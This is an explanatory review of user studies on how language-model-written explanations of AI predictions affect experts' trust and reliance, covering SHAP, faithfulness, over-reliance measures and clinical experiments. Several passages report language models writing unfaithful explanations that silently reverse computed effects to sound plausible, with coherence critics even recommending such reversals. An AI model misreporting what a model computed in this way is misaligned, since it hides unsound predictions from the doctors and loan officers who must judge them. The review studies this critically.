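# How written AI explanations affect experts' trust and decisions: evidence from user studies

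## What narrative explanations are and why they might mislead

A narrative explanation is prose that sets out why an AI system produced a particular output. Doctors, loan officers and other experts now work with systems that give advice but leave the final decision to them, and developers add explanations so that the experts can judge the advice. These explanations used to be mostly charts and lists of numbers, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, can turn the same numbers into readable paragraphs within seconds. Researchers disagree about whether such paragraphs help experts tell good advice from bad or only make them more willing to follow all of it.

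### One prediction in three forms

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, trained a model on 42,464 emergency visits by people with mental health conditions at a hospital in the southern United States. The model estimates the chance that a patient will return within 30 days, which happened after about 27% of the visits. A clinician could receive this estimate in three forms. The first is a bare score, either a probability or just the label "high risk". The second is a bar chart of the factors behind the estimate. For one high-risk patient, the longest bars are for frequent recent visits and a fast heart rate. The third is a short paragraph, written by a language model, that describes the same factors and compares the patient with the others. The clinician might read, for instance, that four visits in two months is far above the average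 of 1.03.

The bars show SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. SHAP is a feature attribution method that takes the gap between a model's average prediction and its prediction for one patient, and divides it among the inputs. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the average risk is 10% and the patient's risk is 15%. Age contributes +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medications −1, which add up to the 5-point gap. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players, who correspond to the inputs here. SHAP calculates how much adding an input to each possible combination of the others changes the prediction, then takes a weighted average of those changes. Suppose a model has only two inputs, and a fast heart rate adds 6 points to the risk on its own but only 2 once the model also has the visit count. The SHAP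 value for heart rate is then 4, the average of 6 and 2.

These numbers describe the model and need not describe causes in the patient. An input with a large SHAP value may be a proxy for something that nobody measured. In the emergency data, the patient's home environment was "unclear or other" for 69% of visits and exercise for 60%, and both categories were among the inputs with high SHAP values. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this probably reflects gaps in the paperwork. A sentence beginning "because the patient's home environment is unclear" presents such a gap as a reason, whereas a bar labelled "home environment: unclear" leaves the clinician to interpret it.

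Developers have a fair reason to prefer sentences to charts. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* points out that a SHAP chart suits a data scientist but is demanding for an anaesthetist to read while putting a patient under. The same review warns that language models can produce fluent but false statements.

### Retellings and self-explanations

The paragraph about the emergency patient is a retelling, because one model computes the risk, SHAP divides it among the inputs, and a language model that had no part in the prediction puts the result into words. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, built a similar system for pain after abdominal surgery. Their language model receives the patient's data, the predicted probability and each input's contribution,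 and returns text. Anyone who has the table of contributions can check a retelling against it line by line.

In a self-explanation, a language model makes the prediction and also writes the reasons for it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury*, for example, a language model works through an elderly patient's risk factors for kidney damage after surgery and arrives at a prediction. On a screen this may look just like a retelling, but it isn't based on a table of contributions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates its reasons by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process, so the reasons are unlikely to be real introspection. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasons than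 incorrect ones did, which makes it harder to recognise a wrong answer by its bad reasons.

Other evidence shows that self-explanations do carry information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's own explanations help other models predict how it will behave. They helped for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. The rest stayed wrong, so the result offers little reassurance to a doctor who has only one answer and one explanation to go on.

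### What makes a text a narrative

In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) distinguish written explanations that are narratives from those that are descriptions. A description lists the inputs that mattered. A narrative connects them into an account of why the model made its prediction, and it has four properties: a continuous structure with a beginning, middle and end; links of cause and effect; fluent language; and a varied vocabulary with active verbs.

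Cedro and Martens give the example of a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants a car loan of 3,632 euros. A model classes her as a good credit risk. The amount pushes the prediction towards "bad risk" (a SHAP value of +0.13), while her age (−0.12), her renting (−0.04), the purpose of the loan and her sex (−0.03 each) push it towards "good". The description lists these five values in order of size, using the same sentence pattern each time. The narrative starts with the amount as a concern, presents her age as offsetting it, adds the smaller factors and concludes that together they outweigh the amount. To show that order matters more in the narrative, Cedro and Martens shuffled the sentences of both texts and measured how much less predictable each became to a language model. The unpredictability score rose by 52% for the narrative and 40% for the description, a modest difference based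 on a single pair of texts.

All four properties concern form, so a text can have all of them and still be wrong. Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph of pure tautology, in which the model makes a prediction because of the data and the result is therefore the outcome. It scored as well as or better than the real narrative on most of the standard counts of varied wording, verbs and connectives. They propose better measures of narrative quality, but these also measure form. One of the narratives they print for the same loan applicant came from a system that had their four rules in its prompt. It ends with the loan amount "tipping the prediction toward a higher risk classification", although the model had classed her as a good risk.

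SHAP gives the size and direction of each input's contribution but not cause and effect, so any causal explanation has to come from the language model's general knowledge. Some developers ask the language model to provide one. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, instruct it to write a plausible, fluent story about why the predictive model could have made its prediction. They also ask for a closing summary and at most eight sentences, partly because both can make a narrative more persuasive. The version of this prompt that Cedro and Martens used tells the language model to suggest why each input mattered and to bring in outside knowledge. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues designed their system so that the language model only rephrases and compares.

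Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, show how much the choice of language model can change a narrative explanation. They gave two language models the same intensive-care patient, the same predicted risk of death and the same SHAP values. Both models named the same main risk factors, but GPT-4o mini wrote brief, formulaic summaries, while GPT-5 mini added disease mechanisms and possible diagnoses. Since the inputs were identical, the added medical content came from GPT-5 mini and not from the model that had predicted the risk. A clinician reading the paragraph cannot tell which content came from which model. GPT-5 mini's fuller reports also scored higher with an automated grader, which gave them 96.0 points out of 100 over 360 patients, compared with 83.5 for GPT-4o mini's, though the score covers the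 whole report, including treatment suggestions.

### Correct, faithful, plausible

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of three things. One is factual correctness, which is agreement with the world and, in a hospital, mostly means agreement with the patient's record. An explanation that describes a patient as homeless when nothing in the record supports it is not factually correct in this sense.

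A narrative explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computed. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, describe a model that predicts exam results. For one student, the lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. Most readers would agree that a lack of family support hurts a student's chances, but the sentence misreports the model. To be faithful, the text must match the SHAP values, and the SHAP values must match the model. Studies of retellings usually test the text and assume the SHAP values are accurate, although *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that such methods only approximate the model and can be unstable.

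*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) adopts a definition of plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to its reader. This depends on what the reader already believes. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because the blood marker at the top was the one they would have guessed. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is.

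A carefully designed system can do well on the first two properties. Two reviewers, a medical student and a graduate student in informatics, checked 100 of the emergency-return paragraphs against the records and the SHAP values and found one error, a 92 that should have been a 93. Results are worse when the prompt encourages interpretation. In a study by He and Martens, 31 of the 100 initial narratives misstated the order, direction or value of some input, although the researchers had deliberately chosen the worst of four batches.

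The errors often favour what sounds sensible. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the direction of every effect in the SHAP tables before giving them to four language models, so that scoring goals, for example, counted against a football team's chance of an award. If the language models had reported the reversed tables about as accurately as the real ones, around 4% of the effects in their narratives would have matched the original direction. Instead, between 15% and 31% did, depending on the language model. In the exam data, the language models most often restored the original direction for the effect of having failed classes before.

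Polishing makes this harder to fix. When He and Martens had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the narratives after an automatic check for errors, the number of unfaithful ones fell from 30 to 3. When they added a second critic that asked for better coherence, 28 remained in one set-up and 25 in another. This critic could even recommend reversing an effect to fit common sense. (Some of the errors in these counts were misreadings by the automatic checker.)

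This kind of error is especially harmful for experts. A model that has learned that failing classes helps a student pass has probably learned something false, and a faithful explanation would show this. If the narrative silently changes that relationship to one that makes sense, the expert loses the best clue that the prediction is unsound.

### Trust, reliance and two rival predictions

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. The two don't always match. For example, a doctor may doubt a system but still follow its advice at the end of a long shift, or rate it highly and overrule it. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead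 of checking for oneself.

These ideas predate language models. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for not using automation that would have helped. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See traced both to poorly calibrated trust, meaning trust that exceeds or falls short of what the machine can do.

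Clinicians who trust a model the right amount overall must still decide whether to trust its advice on each patient. About 70% of the patients whom the emergency model flags do return, so about three flags in ten are false, and the model misses about two thirds of all returns. A clinician may know both figures and still be unable to tell whether a particular flag is false. An explanation is useful if it helps the clinician judge that.

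The error-spotting prediction is that written explanations help experts catch an AI's mistakes, because experts may notice when a stated reason is wrong, while a bare score gives them no reasons to check. For example, if an explanation gives a fast heart rate as the main reason for alarm, a nurse who knows that the patient had just run up the stairs can give the alarm less weight. The rival persuasion prediction is that readers take fluent and coherent reasons as a sign of accuracy and follow the advice more often, whatever its quality.

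| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error-spotting | Experts follow the advice as often as with a bare score, or more often | Experts follow it less often |
| Persuasion | Experts follow the advice more often | Experts follow it more often too |

The predictions differ only when the AI's advice is wrong. An experiment in which the AI is always right cannot distinguish between them, and neither can a questionnaire on trust, because ratings could rise under either prediction.

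Experts can also spot a model's error from a narrative explanation only if the error shows in the stated reasons, and often it does not. For example, the emergency model might wrongly class a patient as low risk because something happened that nobody recorded. The explanation would correctly report no strong risk factors, and the clinician would find no flaw in it. A narrative can persuade readers without revealing such errors, and more than 90% of the lay people whom Martens and colleagues surveyed found the researchers' SHAP-based stories convincing.

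Early clinical results gave little support to the hope that explanations help users resist bad advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the AI, so there was no clear sign that the explanation persuaded them either. But that explanation was a basic display of the most important inputs, and several participants objected that the inputs made no physiological sense. A language model told to write a plausible story would probably have given a physiological reason for each one.

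## How experiments separate calibrated from inflated trust

To test the error-spotting prediction against the persuasion prediction, researchers need cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. Past cases are a convenient source. For the emergency-return model, a researcher could choose 40 old visits whose hospital records show whether the patient came back, including ten the model got wrong, and ask nurses to predict each outcome.

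### Three groups of experts

A minimal experiment randomly assigns the nurses to three groups, which all judge the same 40 visits. The no-AI group sees only the patient's record. The prediction-only group also sees the model's prediction, and the narrative group sees the record, the prediction and a paragraph explaining the prediction. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill, experience and attitude to AI, so a large gap between their answers must come from what they saw.

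The gap between the prediction-only group and the no-AI group is the effect of the advice. The gap between the narrative group and the prediction-only group is the effect of the text. Comparing the narrative group with the no-AI group only shows whether the whole package helps, and this can hide a harmful text. If nurses are right 70% of the time on their own, 80% with a bare prediction and 76% with a narrative, the package looks like a success although the paragraph made decisions worse. (To learn whether the paragraph's content matters or only its presence, researchers need a fourth group that reads a placebo explanation.)

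People often agree with an AI because they would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a nurse ignores the AI's predictions and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If there are only two possible answers, the nurse will still match 70% of the AI's right predictions and only 30% of its wrong ones, which looks like good judgement about when to trust the AI. The no-AI group's answers for the same visits show how much agreement to expect by coincidence.

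*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 lay people predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions, of which roughly 67% to 76% were right, and wrote narrative explanations for them in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only a prediction, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A possible reason is that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. This fits the persuasion prediction, although the researchers had not planned in advance to split the results by whether the AI was right. The experiment also had no group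 without AI, so it cannot show whether the predictions helped anyone.

### A text that helps with one AI and harms with another

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a text does to experts' judgement. Take a made-up experiment with two possible answers per case, in which a narrative makes experts follow right advice a little more often and wrong advice much more often:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and narrative |
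|---|---|---|
| Experts follow right advice | 85% | 95% |
| Experts follow wrong advice | 40% | 70% |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 80% | 82% |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time | 75% | 69% |

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without written explanations, experts follow 68 of the 80 right recommendations (85%) and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). Each case has only two possible answers, so experts who reject a wrong one choose the right one, and they decide 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 76 right recommendations (95%) but reject only 6 wrong ones (30%), for a total of 82. If the AI is right in only 60 cases, the same rates give 51 + 24 = 75 correct decisions without explanations and 57 + 12 = 69 with them. A study of the better AI would report that explanations help, and a study of the worse one that they harm, even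 though experts followed right recommendations and rejected wrong ones at the same rates in both.

The general formula is short. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and experts follow right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, then

final accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

When a text raises *r* by Δ*r* and *w* by Δ*w*, accuracy changes by *a* × Δ*r* − (1 − *a*) × Δ*w*. Setting this to zero gives the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel:

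break-even accuracy = Δ*w* / (Δ*r* + Δ*w*) = 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 75%.

This text improves decisions when the AI's accuracy is above 75% and makes them worse when it is below. If following a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the AI advises sending a sick patient home, Δ*w* counts double and the break-even accuracy rises to 86%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong still become more accurate by following more of it, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, such people decide 50% of cases correctly if they follow half of its advice and 66% if they follow nine tenths. Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. One makes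 people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, while the other makes them follow 90% and overrule the AI only when it is right. Judged by accuracy alone, the two explanations would look equally good.

The break-even formula assumes that experts rely on the AI in the same way when its accuracy changes, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones. The formula also assumes exactly two possible answers. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still choose another wrong one, so with many options final accuracy is lower than the formula gives.

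### Sensitivity and bias

Without the text, experts in the made-up experiment follow right advice 45 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With the text, the difference is 25 points. This drop does not necessarily mean that the text damaged their judgement, because the difference would shrink even if they judged the advice as well as before and had only become more willing to accept it. They already follow 85% of right advice without the text, so that rate can rise by at most 15 points, while their rate for wrong advice has much more room to rise.

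Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It assumes each recommendation leaves the expert with an impression of how believable it is. Right recommendations seem more believable on average than wrong ones, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for the two kinds overlap. The expert follows any recommendation that seems more believable than some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard version, in which both curves have the same width and the distance is in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A negative bias means the expert leans towards accepting.

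Researchers can calculate both from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.04. Without the text, *d′* = 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29 and *c* = −0.39. With the text, *d′* = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 and *c* = −1.08. Sensitivity fell slightly, while experts became much more inclined to accept advice. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.29 and only the threshold had moved until experts followed 95% of right advice, they would have followed 64% of wrong advice. The shift in the threshold therefore accounts for 24 points of the 30-point rise in over-reliance.

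Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which works with odds. The text raises the odds of following right advice from 85:15 to 95:5, a factor of about 3.4, and the odds of following wrong advice from 40:60 to 70:30, a factor of 3.5. These effects are nearly equal, so a regression would show almost no change in discrimination. Discrimination therefore falls steeply in percentage points, slightly in *d′* and hardly at all in odds, so a claim that a text left it unchanged is hard to interpret without the scale and the underlying rates.

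*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides a recent example of such a regression. It measured appropriate reliance as the share of cases in which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Adding natural-language explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points with one style of advice and 3.8 with another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The explanations' effect on how often participants followed advice also did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that participants got better at telling the two apart.

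### Asking for an answer before the advice

In a two-stage experiment, participants judge a case alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. The first answer records what each person would have done without the AI. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge and the AI as advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 used this kind of procedure.

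When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's advice − first estimate).

If a loan officer first puts the risk of default at 10%, the AI estimates 30% and the officer settles on 25%, the weight given to the advice is the officer's shift divided by the initial gap, or 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it. The measure does not depend on whether the advice was accurate, so researchers need to calculate it separately for accurate and inaccurate advice. A narrative that raises the weight equally for both has persuaded officers without helping them tell good advice from bad. The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An officer who moves from 29% to 30% gets a weight of 1 for a change of one percentage point.

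*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two now-common measures for choices between categories. Both use only cases where the participant's first answer differs from the AI's advice.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person switches to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
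| Right | Wrong | Right | Person keeps own right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to be able to tell right advice from wrong.

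Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 lay people, who had to say which of 16 hotel reviews were fake. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's prediction. Highlighting the words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant result, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not significant. They concluded that the participants had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. The data are too imprecise to settle this, since the true fall in relative self-reliance could have been as large as about ten points. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a later experiment with 274 participants, in which explanations containing example cases seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on wrong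 advice.

The two measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether that person relied on the advice. This omission matters for written explanations, because a doctor who first made the same mistake as the AI may notice that its stated reasons are poor and change the answer. Neither measure counts the doctor as having spotted the error.

Signal detection also works with two-stage data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. About 150 of them diagnosed skin lesions or colonoscopy images, and most of the rest were lay people. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a *d′*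 of only about 0.43 and a bias of +0.63, which is a clear tendency to reject the AI's advice. (The bias was negative in the made-up experiment partly because coincidental agreement counted as following the AI.) Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, in 16 variants. Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity or bias when people saw these explanations.

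Since the AI was right 77% of the time, people in these studies would often have done better by accepting more of its advice, so being persuaded can be useful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell why people lose accuracy. It compares their decisions with the best anyone could have made by choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's. Suppose a person and the AI disagree 100 times, the AI is right in 60 cases and the person in the other 40, and an ideal judge can always tell who is right. The ideal judge scores 100, and someone who always sides with the AI scores 60. A participant who sides with the AI 80 times, correctly in 55 of them, and keeps their own answer 20 times, correctly in 15, scores 70. An ideal judge who had to side with the AI exactly 80 times would score 80. The participant therefore loses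 20 points by siding with the AI too often and 10 by choosing the wrong cases. A warning to be more careful might recover some of the 20 points, but recovering the other 10 requires better judgement of individual cases.

Guo and colleagues also criticise classing every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. If an AI is right 95% of the time and nothing about a case looks unusual, following its advice is reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. They add that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is derived from the case and the AI's output, which such a person already understands perfectly. Explanations can help only because real people miss some of that information.

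The two-stage procedure also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that many workplaces show the AI's output from the start. Researchers have also proposed making people answer first as one way to reduce over-reliance. A narrative that barely changes doctors' decisions in a two-stage experiment might therefore change them much more at work.

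### How many errors, and when

Over-reliance is hard to study when the AI is accurate. If the advice is right 90% of the time and each doctor judges 20 cases, each doctor sees only two wrong recommendations. Suppose a narrative raises over-reliance from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group, even if they treat all decisions as independent. That requires more than 190 doctors per group if each sees two wrong recommendations, or about 48 if each sees eight. Experiments with a few dozen experts and a realistic error rate can therefore miss a substantial effect, so a finding of "no significant increase in over-reliance" from such an experiment is weak evidence that over-reliance did not increase.

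Many researchers show participants more errors than the AI would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but they chose hotel reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants' final answers were 54% accurate with the AI's advice alone and 56% accurate with highlighted words. Assuming that participants' first answers were right 55% of the time and that they switched answers at the same rates, an AI that was right 86% of the time would have brought them to about 64% and 68%. Highlighting would look more useful than it did in the experiment, but both groups would fall far short of the 86% they could have reached by always following the AI.

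But people may not keep the same habits when the AI makes more errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each saw 21 invented patients with AI recommendations, which were wrong for 11 of the patients. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right. Their trust declined over one of the two series of cases but not the other. An experiment with this many errors can make clinicians more vigilant than they would be with an AI that is nearly always right.

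What researchers tell participants about the AI also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, participants classified images of dark and light cells. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, gave a second group the same fact as being right 80% of the time, and told a third nothing about its accuracy. In the first phase, on the kind of image where the AI gave bad advice, the error rate was 13% in the group told how often the AI was wrong, 20% in the group told how often it was right, and 29% in the group told nothing. When two experiments on narratives disagree, the cause may therefore be a difference in how their instructions describe the AI.

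The order of the errors can also change the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions came without explanations, so a suggested rating alone can mislead even specialists. If a study of narrative explanations starts with a run of correct advice, participants may already over-rely on the AI so much that the explanations can add little to it.

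Participants may become complacent during a long series of tasks. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, noted that experiments reporting over-reliance often gave participants 20 to 50 tasks in a row, unlike many real jobs. They asked 47 lay people to identify the occupation of each person in 50 short biographies. An AI predicted each occupation, and in half of the groups coloured highlights showed which words had influenced the prediction. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance over time.

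In three of the four groups, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or some 13 points between the first block and the tenth, and participants worked faster over time. The cause could be fatigue or growing trust in the AI, which would also happen in real jobs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks. If fatigue were the cause, these participants should have relied less on wrong predictions, but by one analysis they relied on them more. Among those who worked in short sessions, over-reliance fell slightly without highlights and rose with them, but the groups were small, so this may be noise. Several participants found the many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. The cause of the rise remains unknown, but a narrative may seem safer if it is tested on only the first ten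 cases instead of fifty.

### People, cases and correct answers

In a between-person experiment, each expert works either with narratives or without them, while in a within-person experiment each expert does both. The within-person design needs fewer experts, which helps when specialists are scarce. It needs fewer because a cautious doctor is cautious in both conditions, so differences in caution between doctors cancel out. The drawback is that habits carry over, so a doctor who has just read ten detailed explanations may think differently about a prediction shown without one. To limit this, researchers vary the order of the conditions. They also rotate the cases so that each appears with a narrative for half of the doctors and without one for the others.

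Without such rotation, researchers can mistake differences between cases for effects of the design. Choudhury and colleagues used two series of patients, one with no time limit and the other with 45 seconds per case. Because the patients differed as well as the time limit, the researchers rightly did not attribute differences between the series to time pressure.

The number of cases also limits how far a result generalises. If sixty doctors judge 20 cases each, they make 1,200 decisions, but if the AI is wrong on only four cases, the evidence on over-reliance depends on four texts, one of which may be unusually convincing. If the effect of a narrative varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over four cases has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many doctors take part. With 16 wrong cases, the minimum would be 5 points. Statisticians handle this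 with mixed-effects models, which treat both people and cases as random samples from larger populations. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, allowed trust to vary by participant and by each of their 42 patients. To generalise about the effect of a text, the model must also let that effect vary between cases. An analysis that treats people as a sample but cases as fixed can give a precise result that applies only to those cases.

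Results for lay people also do not necessarily hold for experts. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, cites two studies in which experts were less susceptible to wrong advice, in line with the results for radiologists. Experts have more knowledge to check a narrative against, so the error-spotting prediction is most likely to hold for them. Some studies have included large numbers of specialists. For instance, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied the two measures of Schemmer and colleagues to 223 dermatologists. But studies differ in whom they count as experts. The nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury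 and colleagues came from a paid online panel and reported their own credentials, and many nurses do not normally make diagnoses.

Finally, each study needs a way to establish the right answer. A tissue sample can show whether a skin lesion is cancer, and follow-up shows whether a patient returned or a borrower defaulted. Other studies rely on specialists' judgement. Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4 draft patient cases and their diagnoses from a textbook, checked them against the book, and asked one physician for final approval.

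Errors in the answer key especially distort measures of over-reliance, making experts look more gullible than they are and a persuasive text look less harmful than it is. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 two-choice cases and the key is wrong in a random 5% of them. The key then marks 23 recommendations as wrong, though four of them are right. Experts who follow 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice will appear to follow 48% of wrong advice. The narrative in the made-up experiment would appear to raise over-reliance by about 27 points instead of 30.

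### Trust ratings that diverge from behaviour

Many studies of explanations measure trust with questionnaires, which are easy to use, but the ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. Participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A narrative that raises trust might therefore also reduce checking, although a correlation cannot establish this.

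Behaviour can change while trust ratings stay almost the same. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without highlighted words and 4.40 with them, even though participants switched to correct advice more often when they saw the highlights. A single rating at the end of an experiment also cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because calibrated trust must vary from case to case.

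Choudhury and colleagues therefore asked for trust ratings after every case. Clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so by this measure their trust was at least partly calibrated. But they still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 84% of the right ones. One explanation, based on signal detection, is that wrong advice seemed less believable to the clinicians, but half of the time was still believable enough to accept.

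## Chest X-rays: written reasons compared with heat maps

In one study, physicians reading chest X-rays accepted wrong advice at least as often as the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts prepared all of this advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. The published figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%.

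Gaube and colleagues called 28% of the radiologists "susceptible" because they accepted both wrong diagnoses, while another 28% rejected both. Two cases are too few to identify such types, since deciding each case by coin toss would have led about 25% to accept both and 25% to reject both. The radiologists also rated the advice as poorer when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy.

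The researchers wrote plausible findings to support each wrong diagnosis, so the wrong advice in this experiment included something like written reasons. But no group saw the diagnosis without the findings, so we can't tell how much the findings affected the results.

A second experiment did vary the explanation, using arrows instead of text. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the eight patient cases with 223 physicians and gave them only correct advice. On half of each physician's X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians who were not radiologists. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that non-radiologists benefit more, because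 the main analysis did not test whether the two gains differed, and the radiologists were already right about nine times in ten.

Because the advice was always right, the gain does not show whether the arrows helped physicians see the abnormality or just made them more likely to agree with the advice. The researchers called for tests of explanations that accompany wrong advice.

### One AI presented as four

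Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, including Susanne Gaube, ran such a test with 85 doctors and medical students in *Fool Me Once?* (2024). All had some training in reading chest X-rays and had passed a screening quiz. Some were training to be radiologists, but none had qualified. The researchers wanted people who knew enough not to depend entirely on the AI but would still take its advice seriously. Participants received a voucher worth about $38 for the one-hour study, and the best-performing fifth received double.

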